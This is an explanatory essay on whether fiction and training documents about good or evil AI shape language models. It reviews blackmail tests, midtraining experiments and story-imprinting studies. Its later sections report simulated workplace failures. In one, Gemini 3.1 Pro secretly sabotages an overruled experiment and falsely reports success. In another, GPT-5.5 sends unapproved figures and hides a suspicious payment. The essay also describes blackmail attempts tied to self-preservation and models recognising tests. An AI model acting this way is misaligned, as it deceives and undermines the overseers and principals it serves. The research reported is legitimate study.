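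The same researchers tried using fiction alone. They added well-behaved AIs to out-of-copyright novels, for instance giving Huckleberry Finn a cheerful and loyal AI companion. This improved a model's choices much less than the targeted documents did. The researchers point out that most of the words in a novel are about other characters, scenery and plot, and that the targeted documents closely resembled the test questions. Kutasov and colleagues had more success with stories, perhaps because their stories explained an AI's reasons or because their models were larger.

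If a novel about a good AI has little influence on a model, a novel about a bad one may also have little. Researchers could test this by removing only fiction from one model's training text, and only safety papers, news and forum posts from another's. The safety papers are a plausible source of bad influence, because they explain more clearly than most films why an AI might deceive its makers.

Anthropic's public statement was broader than many reports of it. In the post quoted by Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", which would include an essay by Yudkowsky as well as a summary of *The Terminator*. The research post names science fiction, but only as the "most likely" source of Claude's expectations, and it describes no test of that guess.

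The headlines about Claude's blackmail attempts left out the uncertainty about what caused them. Leistner (2026), in *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*, presents the cause as fictional stories online, and Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) narrows it to one genre. The Next Web (2026) writes that "Claude did what the stories said it would do." Saying that films taught Claude to blackmail people would go even further. HAL and Skynet kill people who try to switch them off, but neither blackmails anyone. Claude might have picked up the motive from a film about them, but blackmail is much more common in stories about humans.

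### Learning from human characters

Stories about humans can affect an assistant too. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 very short stories in which one person helps another. In 100 of them, the helper gives good advice until insulted, then gives subtly harmful advice in the same friendly tone. The trained model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations in which the user became rude, and in none in which the user stayed polite. The stories contained no AIs and did not cover the situations in the test conversations.

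The model could also pick up preferences that no character stated. In another set of stories, a helper gives sound advice about spreadsheets while the narration hints at reluctance, for instance by describing fingers that pause over the keyboard. A second model, Kimi K2.6, became less likely to choose spreadsheet work after training on these stories.

*Story Imprinting* describes an affinity effect, in which an assistant takes on more from characters who resemble it. In one experiment, helpful characters started talking about bees when told not to do something, while dismissive characters talked about crows. The assistant mostly picked up the habit of talking about bees.

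If the effect extends to famous fiction, HAL should be a worse influence than Skynet. HAL is courteous, well-informed and useful for much of the film, like a good assistant, while Skynet never holds a conversation in the first two *Terminator* films. A fictional human secretary who is resentful but obliging might be a worse influence than either. Nobody has tested this, and the experiments used small sets of stories on finished models, which is very different from including a novel among billions of pages of pretraining data.

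### How long the effects last

OpenAI used a larger model, about the size of its o4-mini, to repeat part of Tice and colleagues' work. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, describes three versions of the model, one trained on documents about good AIs, one on documents about bad AIs and one on neither. All three then learned to reason about mathematics, code and other problems, without any safety training.

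On the original multiple-choice questions, the versions ranked in the expected order, with smaller gaps. On most conversational tests, the versions trained on good and bad documents had similar results, and both did at least as well as the version trained on neither. Tests where the model acted as an agent showed no significant difference overall. OpenAI suggests that training on documents about misbehaviour of any kind may make the subject more prominent to a model, so that later training can build on it.

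The exception was the blackmail test, where the model trained on documents about good AIs behaved better than the one trained on documents about bad AIs. This gives some support to Anthropic's account, but it was one test among many, and the result was reversed on another.

Later training can also override what a model has read. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a world in which an AI assigns ships to trade routes. They trained a model on many documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, even when breaking it would be more profitable. Then they gave it 8,192 practice examples in which the charter and profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers repeated the training with 164 of the examples changed to favour profit, the figure fell to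 13%.

By the same reasoning, a modest amount of post-training could overcome bad expectations from fiction if it covered the right situations, which it hadn't in the blackmail tests. The text a model is trained on earlier seems to matter most where later training is ambiguous or doesn't cover the situation. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found the same kind of effect. Two models given identical later training ended up with different values because they had first been trained on different descriptions of how they should behave.

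The two ship-assigning models sounded alike in conversation. Both knew the charter and endorsed it about equally, although one of them usually ignored it when a cheaper ship was available. This is a good reason to give little weight to what chatbots say about their own characters. Some chatbots have named Data when asked which fictional AI they resemble, but critics and fans already compare chatbots with Data in writing, so a model could repeat the comparison without being anything like him.

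### Failures after the blackmail stopped

Anthropic says its later models never resort to blackmail in the original test. Kutasov and colleagues write that Claude Opus 4.5's score of zero does not guarantee safety. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also scored near zero, after Anthropic had trained it on scenarios like the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in very different situations. Newer models may also recognise the blackmail test from descriptions of it in their training data.

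Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, looked for other failures in simulated workplaces. In one simulation, Gemini 3.1 Pro works on an experiment that will remove a model's ability to report on its own inner states. After the project leader overrules its objection, Gemini secretly replaces a file so that the experiment will do nothing, then reports that the run was successful. It admits what it did only when the leader asks directly about unreported changes.

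Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid it in 11 of them. It also remarked in 12 of its runs that the situation might be a test. Among the 11 other models, only Kimi K2.6 hid any interference, and it did so once. Several Claude models interfered without permission but told the team. The researchers had searched for scenarios that would produce failures, so these numbers are not a sound basis for ranking the models.

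An AI that sabotages its makers to protect another AI could have come from science fiction, but a second case is less like those stories. A company founder asks GPT-5.5 to help close his business, and it sends investors a figure that the company's lawyer hasn't approved. It leaves a suspicious $35,000 payment to the founder out of a reply to an investor, and later removes the payment from a spreadsheet. It refuses only when he asks it to rewrite the board's minutes. GPT-5.5 behaves like an employee who finds it hard to say no, and better stories about robots might not do much to change that.

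### Better bedtime stories

Ed Finn, who writes the newsletter Imagination Everywhere, makes the most enthusiastic case for new stories. In *Better Bedtime Stories for AI* (2026), he describes the training of AI models as a failure of parenting. Parents choose stories that teach children to be brave and generous, he argues, but we have given AI models thousands of stories about our worst fears of them. He thinks removing the bad material isn't enough, because models also need examples of robots behaving well.

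Tice and colleagues' results support Finn on that last point, since adding good examples did far more than removing AI material. He is less accurate about Anthropic's method. He writes that Anthropic found training on artificial documents insufficient, and that adding stories worked much better than the documents alone. Adding stories did help, but the stories were artificial documents too, and Anthropic got its best results with such documents by mixing stories with plainer descriptions of how Claude should behave. Finn also doesn't discuss the rewritten novels that had so little effect, or the advice chats that worked without any robots.

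The comparison with children is still useful because good children's stories, full of wolves and witches, usually let the hero be tempted. Similarly, many of the documents that worked for Tice and colleagues show an AI considering the bad option and turning it down. Hopeful fiction for humans is difficult mainly because people have to want to watch it, but training text doesn't need to entertain anyone. Few people would watch a film in which a computer reads that it is about to be replaced and simply finishes answering the emails, but that story might make good training text.
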